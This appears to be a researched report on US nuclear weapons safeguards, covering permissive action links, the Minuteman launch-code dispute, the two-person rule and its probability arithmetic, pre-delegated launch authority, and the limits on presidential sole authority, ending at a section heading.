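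The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for change. They considered the weapons adequately safe "within the limits of the operational requirements imposed upon them" and distrusted any device that might bypass the normal chain of command. They also argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. The lawyer rightly replied that this was a false issue, since a lock could be worth having without improving both. He was most disturbed by the impression that commanders in the field would fire almost automatically when they believed they were under attack, without waiting for the president.

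A military task force under General Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints a commentary on the declassified record. Commanders had instructions not to fire, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the US commander in Europe. But the task force also recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, and thought permissive links would help. The instructions worked only if commanders obeyed them, and the State Department's lawyer had doubted that they would.

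In April 1962 Kennedy approved sending more weapons to Europe for allied forces, and in the same directive ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop PALs for them as soon as practicable. At his request, Wiesner worked out what a crash program would cost. His memorandum of May 29, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four purposes a lock might serve, in order of technical difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single psychotic individual, which existing measures already did in part. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat. The hardest was to keep a weapon useless after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it. Wiesner said no lock could fully achieve this until engineers found a way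 to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

He gave the president five options:

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
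| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | The above, plus US forces' NATO weapons, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | The above, plus US weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On June 6 Kennedy chose the fifth option. It cost eight times as much as the first, but the first three would have left every American unit's weapons unlocked. Locks on allied weapons alone could not stop an American commander from firing without orders. Kennedy also asked for urgent research on more advanced devices. A memorandum listed in the *Document Library*, The President and the Bomb's online collection of nuclear records, shows that the program received the highest national priority the following March.

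### How the lock works

The details of PALs are secret, but public sources agree on the general design. The earliest PALs were ordinary mechanical combination locks. As a stopgap, Wiesner planned to fit one over the arming-plug socket on some bombs. The custodian would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for several short-range weapons, in safes that could destroy their contents. Longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. He had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon whose small size posed a special problem.

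The first coded switches used four digits, which soldiers entered with a portable device. Later versions used six and then twelve. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. Limiting the number of tries gives more protection than adding digits. If a lock with a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, allowed ten tries, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it, however long he kept the weapon. Later PALs limit the number of tries, and the most advanced also disable the weapon after repeated failures, so it has to go back to a factory.

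The position of the lock is as important as the code. A lock over a socket guards one opening and leaves everything behind it in working order, so someone with enough time and knowledge could try to go around it, as a car thief bypasses an ignition lock. Wiesner therefore recommended that future weapons have an electronic lock inside their electronic package. A thief would then have to work inside the weapon without a reliable plan of it, and get past features that may ruin essential parts if they detect him. Designers are also said to have encrypted some of the information that a warhead needs to detonate properly, which would remain unreadable even if a thief removed the lock.

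Columbia University's overview of PALs repeats a weapons designer's remark that bypassing one is like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". This suggests that a bypass would be very difficult, but not necessarily impossible. The Pentagon's safety standards are similarly modest, describing coded devices as delaying deliberate unauthorized acts. The delay gives troops time to recover or destroy the weapon.

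In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Steven Bellovin (2004) says that a permissive action link (PAL) is supposed to stop people including enemy states, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, and that concern about allies was the original motive. He also notes that the device was first called a "prohibited" action link. The later name for the same lock is easier for an officer to accept.

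### Who holds the code

Wiesner's memorandum left open who would hold the combinations. Any level of command could hold them, he wrote, from a distant headquarters down to the American custodian beside the weapon. If necessary, the government could release the combination to the custodians and restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before the locks. The same hardware could therefore favor either the Always or the Never requirement, depending only on who the government decided should know the combination.

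The higher in the chain of command the code is held, the more the weapon depends on communications. But Wiesner saw that this added dependence might be small. A force that fires only on orders already needs a way to receive them, and the same message can carry the code, so an attack that cuts off the code would have cut off the order anyway. A lock reduces readiness much more in a unit that expects to fire without an order, as the State Department's lawyer suspected the units in Europe did.

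In practice the code does add some risk. A commander might recognize a partly garbled order as genuine, but a code with one wrong digit is useless. Wiesner warned that giving different weapons different numbers could make the arrangements very complicated. Using one number for all of them would be simpler, but a single leak would then compromise every weapon. Changing the codes regularly, which Nuclear Weapon Archive describes as normal practice, limits the damage from a leak, but every weapon and every code holder must then receive the new version. In 1995 the United States began building an electronic system to manage the codes, and it was fully working in 2001.

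### Missiles and submarines

Kennedy's order covered only weapons committed to NATO, not the long-range force in the United States, which included Minuteman, an intercontinental missile kept ready in underground silos. In August 1963 the Defense Department put off a decision about locks for Minuteman until it had considered a feasibility report, according to The President and the Bomb (2018).

No allied soldiers were near these missiles, so the original argument for PALs did not apply to them, but the worry about American commanders did. General Horace Wade, who had served under Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command, later recalled worrying that Power controlled so many weapons and could launch the force under certain conditions. Strategic Air Command held far more destructive power than the units in Europe, but it got its locks later.

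Even the shorter-range weapons were slow to get PALs. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that a variety of tactical weapons still had none, and fitting them took about two more years. Many weapons kept the old mechanical locks well into the 1980s.

The Navy was the last service to adopt launch codes held outside the crew. A submerged submarine is hard to reach, and its value as a deterrent depends on surviving an attack that may destroy the headquarters ashore, so relying on an outside code threatens the Always requirement more on a submarine than at an air base. American missile submarines relied on crew procedures until 1996 or 1997. Now some of the keys needed for a launch sit in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order.

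### Did the Minuteman code consist of zeros?

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of American nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks on Minuteman and then quietly set them all to 00000000. The checklist required crews to make sure that every digit was still zero. In Blair's view, the command worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might obstruct a wartime order. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, believed that he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

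The Air Force denied the story to Congress in 2014, writing that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. It also explained, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), that crews must first enable a missile and then command it to launch from two control centers, with codes that the centers do not store.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 shows a panel with eight code wheels and states that they are normally set to 00000000. The zeros could have been just the wheels' resting position, but the launch checklist contains no step for changing them. A crew member only had to turn a switch for the panel to release a "secure code" that enabled the missiles.

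Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes a program that relaxed the two-person rule so that one crew member could sleep on duty. To compensate, the command had to remove the enable code from the control center, ending its "independent launch capability." New panels required a code that would arrive only with a launch order. The revised checklist, from 1978, was the first to include a step for inserting an unlock code. The Air Force's description of codes kept outside the control centers is therefore accurate for the later system but misleading about the years before 1977.

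Both sides may be right about the zeros. If the panel stored the real enabling code and released it when the wheels were set to zero, then it never sent eight zeros to a missile, and the Air Force's sentence is literally true. Blair's practical point would still hold, because the crews could enable their missiles without hearing from anyone outside.

Blair's two accounts differ on one point. In 2004 he described locks that the command had installed and then defeated, but the documents he cited in 2015 show that new hardware arrived in 1977. The older panels may never have been able to require a code from outside. In that case, nobody sabotaged the lock that McNamara thought he had ordered as secretary of defense, because Minuteman never had it. Either way, he was wrong for decades about a control he considered essential, and the people who could have corrected him worked for the organization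 that had resisted it. The 1977 change was made partly to save money on crews, although Blair had also been pressing the Air Force about terrorists.

### What a code cannot decide

PALs separate custody of a weapon from the ability to use it, and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse shows how far that separation can go. Ukraine had what was then the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system, so Ukraine could not readily fire the weapons. It agreed to give them up in 1994.

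A lock also gives power to whoever designs it and manages its codes. The United States has generally wanted other nuclear states to have good locks, since an unauthorized launch by anyone could start a war. It offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971 and helped France indirectly, by having American scientists tell French ones when they were on the wrong track. It turned down a Chinese request in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapon designs. Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable Pakistan's arsenal. A buyer can rule this out only by inspecting the lock completely, and may then learn how to defeat it.

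Once the president has authorized a strike and the codes have gone out, the lock gives much less protection. War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president gives an order, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first, limited strike. Commanders at war need flexibility, so control loosens just when leaders most want to stop the fighting from spreading. Separate codes for individual weapons could keep the rest of the arsenal locked, unless leaders have already released the other codes as a precaution.

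A 1975 document in The President and the Bomb's *Categories of DOE Designed PAL Systems* describes the locks as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls exercised over nuclear weapon employment". Those controls have to do what the locks cannot, starting with keeping the codes from unauthorized people. Some early combination locks used five numbers, split between two people so that neither knew the whole sequence.

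## What does a two-person rule prevent, and what does it cost?

Splitting a combination between two people is one use of the two-person rule. The rule is meant to stop one disloyal, unbalanced or careless crew member from doing serious harm alone, whereas a coded lock restrains the whole crew.

### Who counts as the second person

The U.S. Air Force (2020) instruction on nuclear safety and security requires more than the presence of a second person. A commander must authorize each member of the team. Both must have passed a reliability screening and the required training, and the task must be part of their assigned duties. Each must also be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure. A loyal guard who doesn't understand a missile's wiring therefore can't serve as the second person while a technician rewires it.

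Anyone who sees something wrong must step in at once and then report it. The two-person rule applies in "no-lone zones", areas where nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts. The Air Force marks these zones only on the inside, so that outsiders cannot use the signs to find them. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if he touched nothing. As an exception, one person in a group of three or more may use the lavatory unobserved if it gives no access to anything important. An emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon also justifies breaking the rule, but a war exercise does not.

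The official aim of the two-person rule has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the rule as a way to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" commit an unauthorized act. The 2020 instruction describes the aim as minimizing and detecting opportunities for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, since two people who work a long shift together cannot watch each other every second.

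### How a Minuteman crew launches

The best-known use of the rule is in the underground launch control centers of the Minuteman force. A commander and a deputy staff each center and have primary responsibility for ten missiles. According to *Minuteman Missile*, a National Park Service history of the sites in South Dakota, each officer during the Cold War started his shift by putting his own padlock on a red metal box that held the launch keys. Neither officer could then open the box without the other.

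A launch order would have come over a speaker as a coded message. Both officers had to check it against secret authentication codes, which crews called "cookies", and agree that it was genuine before unlocking the box and taking out the keys. They would then strap themselves into their chairs, the deputy would arm the missiles, and on the commander's count both would turn their keys together. According to the Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Today's crews must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, which is too many for one person's hands.

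The commander's panel also had an "inhibit" switch that sent a command to stop a launch. Cannon (2018), in *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, recalls that a plastic cover could protect the panel against accidental bumps. Crews normally left it open because safety rules required instant access to the inhibit switch.

All this produces only one "launch vote". A missile normally needs a second vote, from another center in the same squadron or from an airborne command post. However, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote, to give other centers time to notice it and cancel it. This implies that a lone vote eventually takes effect if nobody cancels it, although one of the officers Wiese interviewed says flatly that a crew cannot launch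 by itself. Letting a lone vote take effect would make sense under the Always requirement, because after an attack only one center might be left to retaliate.

As a safeguard, the Air Force requires in peacetime that at least two centers be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one center can do so, its crew must normally erase the launch codes from the center's equipment, and both officers must stay awake. Otherwise, someone has to lock the affected missiles in a safe position by hand. At high readiness, headquarters can let a lone center have launch codes, but then two full crews must share the center. At least two of the four officers must be awake at all times, and both crews must authenticate an order before acting on it.

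A single center cannot veto an authorized launch either, because several centers together can override it, according to Wiese. If all the crews stop communicating, the missiles start accepting commands from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* notes that they still cannot fire without a valid launch command from people.

### The people behind the keys

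The two-person rule depends on the reliability of the people in it, so the United States screens them through the Personnel Reliability Program. The program's manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), divides the jobs into two classes. People in "critical" positions, such as missile crews, have both access to weapons and the technical knowledge to misuse them, while people in "controlled" positions, such as many guards, have access but not the knowledge.

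A certifying official, normally the unit's commander, interviews each candidate and reviews their security investigation, personnel file and medical history. The official looks for technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Debts, heavy drinking and unexplained wealth are warning signs. Screening continues after certification, with drug tests and a new investigation every five years. Members must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability.

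The official can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year, while a problem is resolved. Someone who no longer meets the standard loses certification, subject to review by a second official. A new member may work with interim certification until a full investigation is complete, but the manual forbids pairing two such people. Two relatively unknown team members are a weaker check on each other.

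The program screens for both halves of the always/never dilemma. Wiese writes that it weeds out people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Officers who pass both tests and can also bear the work are hard to find. According to a 1963 magazine article quoted by the National Park Service, the job needed an intelligent officer, but the more intelligent he was, the sooner the routine would bore him. Crews passed the time with cards, magazines and work toward master's degrees.

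The program depends partly on its members to report their own problems. But an officer who admits to depression or money trouble may lose his duties, at least for a while, which gives him a reason to keep quiet.

The rule also requires more staff, since every post needs at least two qualified people around the clock. When Strategic Air Command began letting one Minuteman officer sleep on duty in the 1970s, it cut its crews by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. The current rules still let one officer sleep, except when the authentication codes are unlocked, when someone may have compromised a code, or when most visitors are present. For much of a quiet shift, then, only one person is awake at the controls, and locks and tamper-evident seals provide part of the protection that a second person would.

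### The arithmetic of extra keyholders

A k-of-n rule requires any k of n keyholders to agree before an action can go ahead. The strict two-person rule inside a launch center is 2-of-2. Suppose each keyholder has a 0.95 probability of being available when needed and a 0.01 probability of being willing to misuse the system, independently of the other keyholders. These numbers are invented, since nobody has good figures for either probability, but they show how the rules compare.

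If p is the probability that any one keyholder is available, the probability that at least k of n are available is given by the binomial formula:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For a 2-of-3 rule, all three keyholders are available with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and exactly two are available with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135. The probability that at least two are available is therefore about 0.993. The same calculation with 0.01 in place of 0.95 gives the probability that enough keyholders are willing to misuse the system.

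| Rule | System available | Misuse possible |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 95% | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | about 99.3% | about 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | about 99.9% | about 0.001% |

Moving from one keyholder to a 2-of-2 rule cuts the risk of misuse by a factor of 100 but nearly doubles the chance that the system is unavailable, from 5% to 9.75%. This is the simplest form of the always/never conflict. Adding a spare keyholder largely removes it, because a 2-of-3 rule reduces both risks compared with a single keyholder. A 3-of-5 rule reduces them further, but these rules require training, screening and protecting more people. If either of two keyholders could act alone, availability would rise from 95% to 99.75%, but the risk of misuse would roughly double, to 1.99%.

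Minuteman squadrons use the same principle. Each has five launch control centers, and any two can normally supply the votes needed to launch, so losing one or two does not disable the squadron.

### When keyholders fail together

The gains in the table depend on keyholders failing independently, but real keyholders often don't. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice from Sandia National Laboratories, opens with two robberies in which one threat was enough to make both keyholders comply. In 1983, robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport learned from an insider which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault. They poured flammable liquid over both guards and left with three tons of gold. In 2004, gangs took hostages from the households of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, who both had keys to the vault. The two men went to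 work as usual and let the robbers in after closing time.

Keyholders can also collude for much less serious reasons. The National Park Service tells of a missile officer who wanted to listen to a football game on the radio system that headquarters used for unannounced checks. An officer at another center agreed to answer the check in his name and phone him the details. The prank was harmless, but officers at separate centers had agreed to deceive headquarters.

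A shared belief can do the same damage without any agreement. Suppose that in 98% of situations no keyholder would misuse the system, but in the other 2% a false report of an attack makes each of them 50% likely to do so. Each keyholder's average risk is still 1%, so screening them one at a time would reveal no difference. But in that 2% of situations, there is a 50% chance that at least two out of three keyholders would misuse the system, and the same chance that at least three out of five would. The overall risk of misuse is then 1% under either rule, the same as with a single keyholder, and a 2-of-2 rule only reduces it to 0.5%.

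Forged orders are especially hard to guard against because they exploit loyalty. If a forgery matches the authentication codes, every conscientious officer who checks it will wrongly conclude that it is valid. Adding more officers with the same codes does not help, and a reliability program that selects people who will turn their keys on a valid order makes them more likely to obey a forged one. Protection has to come from keeping the codes away from forgers, so the U.S. Air Force forbids any individual, courier team or installation team to have a combination of codes that would reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon.

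A single fault can also make many weapons unavailable at once. In October 2010, a fault cut off communication with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes, as Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. The officers were presumably all at their posts, and a spare keyholder in each center would not have restored the connection.

The most important common cause is a shared superior. Let r be the probability that this person gives a wrongful order that all the keyholders obey, and let m be the probability of misuse from the independent calculation. The total risk is r + (1 − r) × m, which is never less than r. If r is one in a thousand, the risk under a 2-of-2 rule rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Under 3-of-5 it rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, so the three extra keyholders barely reduce the total risk. The same limit applies when several employees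 must approve access to an AI model's weights but all answer to one executive.

Missile crews share superiors at several levels. The Department of Defense calls the reliability program "the commander's program" and makes the commander solely accountable for judging who is fit for duty. A commander who is careless, or who prefers pliable subordinates, can weaken every team in the unit at once. But the U.S. Air Force lets a commander visit a launch center while one of its officers sleeps only if he does not know the current unlock codes and has never had access to the studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen.

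Those limits cannot help when a wrongful order comes through proper channels. Major Harold Hering asked the Air Force how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The crews' checks establish that an order is authentic, but not that the president who gave it is sane.

The total risk can fall below r only if at least one required key belongs to someone the superior cannot command. Suppose one of the two keyholders in the 2-of-2 example is such an outsider and still has a 1% chance of going along with misuse. The total risk falls from about 0.11% to about 0.011%. Availability stays at 90.25%, provided the outsider is as easy to reach as the colleague he replaces and would consent to every proper order. The Atomic Energy Commission's civilian custodians came closest to this role, but they too had to obey the president.

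## Who may give the order, and what if that person is dead or wrong?

A launch crew can check that an order is authentic, but nobody has to approve the president's decision to give it. A president in full contact with his forces could therefore order a strike that no sensible person would order. An attack could also kill the president or cut him off before he orders retaliation, which threatens the Always requirement. The United States prepared for a dead or unreachable president by giving certain generals advance authority to use nuclear weapons, but it has never settled what to do about a reckless president.

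### Eisenhower's advance authority

In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no fast way to get an order from the White House to its forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how President Eisenhower asked his National Security Council in February 1956 to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him. Eisenhower expected the commander to defend himself with every weapon at hand. In April he gave air defense forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory.

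Air defense was the easiest case for pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers point out that defensive weapons are useful for only a few minutes, so waiting for an order may waste them. They would also explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so a mistaken shot would put less pressure on the Soviet Union to strike back than a bomb on Soviet soil would.

Eisenhower soon went further. On May 22, 1957, he approved an authorization for emergencies "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or his stand-in. A draft from that February, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (in President and the Bomb), limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

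Officials then spent more than two years turning the authorization into instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower closely supervised the drafting. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that a rapid response might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would learn of the instructions and restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

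The finished instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response without an order:

- a nuclear attack on the United States, or missiles launched at it from a submarine;
- an air or missile attack on a major US force;
- a major assault on foreign territory that major US forces occupied.

The commander also had to be unable to get a decision from the president in time, and his authority lapsed once he could reach the president or a successor. These terms excluded border skirmishes but mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. The heads of Strategic Air Command and Atlantic Command also held this authority. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had it at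 various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

The commander himself judged whether these conditions held, which weakened them. He decided whether an assault was "major", whether there was time to call Washington, and whether he had tried hard enough to get through. Eisenhower trusted his commanders to respect the limits, but at least one of them had spoken as if he might not. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Massing planes met none of the conditions in the instructions Eisenhower later approved.

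### The "Furtherance" review

President Kennedy kept the instructions in force. Ten days after he took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

President Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes an aide's notes of the briefing. If commanders could not reach the president, they were to turn to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The country had no vice president at the time, because Johnson had left that office to become president when Kennedy died. The plan passed over the Speaker of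 the House, who was next in line by law.

The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record a greater danger in the instructions themselves. On October 14, Johnson's advisers told him that if the president was dead or missing during an attack, the existing orders required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. The advisers recommended three changes. The response could be limited in size and directed at one country, because the attack might be small or accidental. A conventional attack would get a conventional response. Commanders would receive two documents instead of one, the second summarizing nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes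 the next day.

A commander who followed the old orders might have destroyed China, with full authorization, in response to a Soviet accident. Pre-delegation fixes a decision before anyone knows the facts. Extreme secrecy makes this worse because few people can notice a bad instruction. Burr could not establish why nobody had corrected these orders earlier, even though McNamara had spent years arguing for more flexible war plans.

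It is unclear whether any pre-delegation survives. Knight-Boyle writes that presidents gradually cut it back and then abolished it. The last formal delegation apparently ended in 1992, when the commander of North American air defense lost his severely restricted authority to use low-yield weapons. But Feaver and Geers found no public confirmation either way, and Burr suggested that plans for keeping a lawful successor alive and in contact might have replaced pre-delegation. Their caution seems justified, since the government hid the existence of the pre-delegation instructions until the early 1980s. In 2001 it still withheld parts of Eisenhower's text, apparently because they related to current war plans.

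### Three ways to replace an absent president

Feaver and Geers compare pre-delegation with presidential succession and with "devolution", in which military command passes automatically down a list of officials and officers. They are mainly interested in whether cyber operations need similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | The vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the senior senator of the majority party and the cabinet | A lawful civilian leader has full presidential powers | It may be too slow, and an attack could kill or isolate most of the people on the list |
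| Devolution | The secretary of defense, then the highest-ranking officer still in contact, and so on | Command passes quickly | It departs from the legal succession and may be unconstitutional |
| Pre-delegation | Selected commanders, under conditions the president has set | The president keeps legal authority and can set the limits | The commander must already have everything he needs to launch |

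Even if a successor survives, he may not be ready. Nuclear plans are so secret and complicated that Feaver and Geers doubt whether more than a handful of people in the line of succession could manage a nuclear war. Devolution avoids this problem by favoring people who know the plans, but it creates what Feaver and Geers call "multiple presidents". If communications with the secretary of defense fail, a general takes command, and the link then recovers and fails again, each man may reasonably believe he is in charge. The arrangement in the 1964 notes, which gave power to McNamara instead of the Speaker, shows how easily practical plans depart from the law.

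Pre-delegation has a better legal basis because the commander carries out an order the president has already given, on conditions the president chose. It is also cheap compared with building communications that could survive any attack. In theory the president regains control once he is back in touch, though Feaver and Geers expect this to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

A commander whom the president has authorized to order the use of nuclear weapons can also make an unauthorized order look authorized, so the safeguards further down the chain cannot restrain him. The president can reduce this risk only by choosing commanders carefully, giving the authority to few of them, and limiting the weapons it covers.

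A government also has to decide how much to reveal. Revealing that generals can retaliate without the president strengthens deterrence, because an enemy then has less to gain from killing him, but revealing the details could help the enemy defeat the arrangement. The United States kept the arrangement almost completely secret, so it lost part of the deterrent benefit while still accepting the full risk of a commander's misjudgment. Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, did tell Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

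### How one person came to decide alone

The president's sole authority to order nuclear attacks began as an attempt to stop them. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the order for the air force to bomb Hiroshima and to drop further bombs as they became ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later described President Truman's part as "noninterference".

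On August 10, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote on the report, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had offered to surrender that morning. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

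Truman held to this position when the military sought custody of the bombs in 1948. He told James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Coded locks did not exist yet, so keeping the bombs away from officers was the surest way to prevent that. He was concerned with the Never requirement, and had soldiers in mind rather than a future president.

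The United States had earlier accepted a second consent, at least on paper, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. According to Knight-Boyle, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement. In 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee, alarmed by talk of using the bomb in Korea, came to Washington and asked for a written promise of consultation. Truman stated only his "desire" to keep him informed. Eisenhower later agreed to a procedure for deciding jointly with Britain when circumstances allowed.

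Soviet missiles then gave sole authority a new justification. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Detecting the attack, assessing it and finding the president take up much of that time, so he might have less than ten minutes to decide. One person can act within that time, while a committee might not. Truman adopted the rule to prevent nuclear use, but the strongest argument for it now is the Always requirement.

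This defense covers only a response to an attack already under way. The president may also order the first nuclear strike of a war, at a time of his choosing, and no law requires him to consult anyone beforehand. The Never requirement bars only unauthorized use, so it does not protect against an unwise order from the president.

### What may an officer refuse?

Major Harold Hering asked his question about the president's sanity in late 1973, while Richard Nixon was in office. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training in California to be a Minuteman launch officer. The Air Force took him off the course and, when he asked for other duties, moved to discharge him.

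At his hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". The board recommended discharging him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership", and he left the service in 1975. A senior general claimed that Hering had hedged on whether he would launch, but Hering denied this and said he had always been willing to follow orders. He had assumed that some check on the president existed and wanted to know what it was.

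The Air Force's position makes some sense, because two officers in an underground launch center cannot tell whether enemy missiles are on the way or what the president's advisers have told him. If they needed persuading before they launched, deterrence would depend on the opinions of people with almost no information. So someone with more information has to examine the order before it reaches them, but the law is unclear about who must do so.

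Others shared Hering's worry. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, was so concerned about Nixon's behavior that he told military officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if the president ordered a launch. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made a similar request of officers in the final days of Donald Trump's first term. Neither request had clear legal force, and the chairman is not in the chain of command. An officer could still have obeyed the president directly. In both cases senior officials saw a gap, but a country can hardly count on every future secretary or general to improvise in the same way.

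In November 2017, after Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", senators held a public hearing on the authority to order a nuclear strike. It was the first on the subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee in 41 years, according to the transcript, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 2019). General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, testified that the military "does not blindly follow orders". A nuclear strike must meet the same legal tests as any other attack. It must serve a military need, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Officers must refuse an illegal order.

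Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler what he would do with an order that had not gone through the proper process. Kehler said he would reply that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, suggested the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply. If the commander still refused, the president could replace him or the secretary, but the country would have "a real constitutional crisis". An officer's refusal might therefore delay a strike without preventing it, although a delay of even a few hours could matter if the president was drunk or enraged.

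Feaver, who also testified, distinguished cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. If warning systems detect an attack and the president orders retaliation, Feaver expected the military to obey. But a president who calls in a rage and demands a strike would need the cooperation of many people, who would ask what had happened and slow him down. This is a reasonable answer to the popular fear that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim, but it depends on the president calling people who are willing to ask questions.

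A reckless president would be harder to stop during a crisis or a war, because officers would already expect nuclear orders and a legal justification would be easier to find. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that there is not much protection against "the president being erratic in a war". He thought, for example, that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans could pass the test of proportionality. Military lawyers have also reviewed the prepared options in the president's book of war plans, so an officer would find it harder to object to one of those than to a plan the president had just invented.

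Any refusal would also have to come early. The command center could send the order to the forces about a minute after the president gave it, and the crews would presume that it was legal. Two of a squadron's five crews can normally launch its missiles, so the other three could not stop a launch by refusing. Only a few senior officers therefore have the practical power to object. Their duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, and a legal strike can still be a catastrophic mistake.

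### Proposals for a second consent

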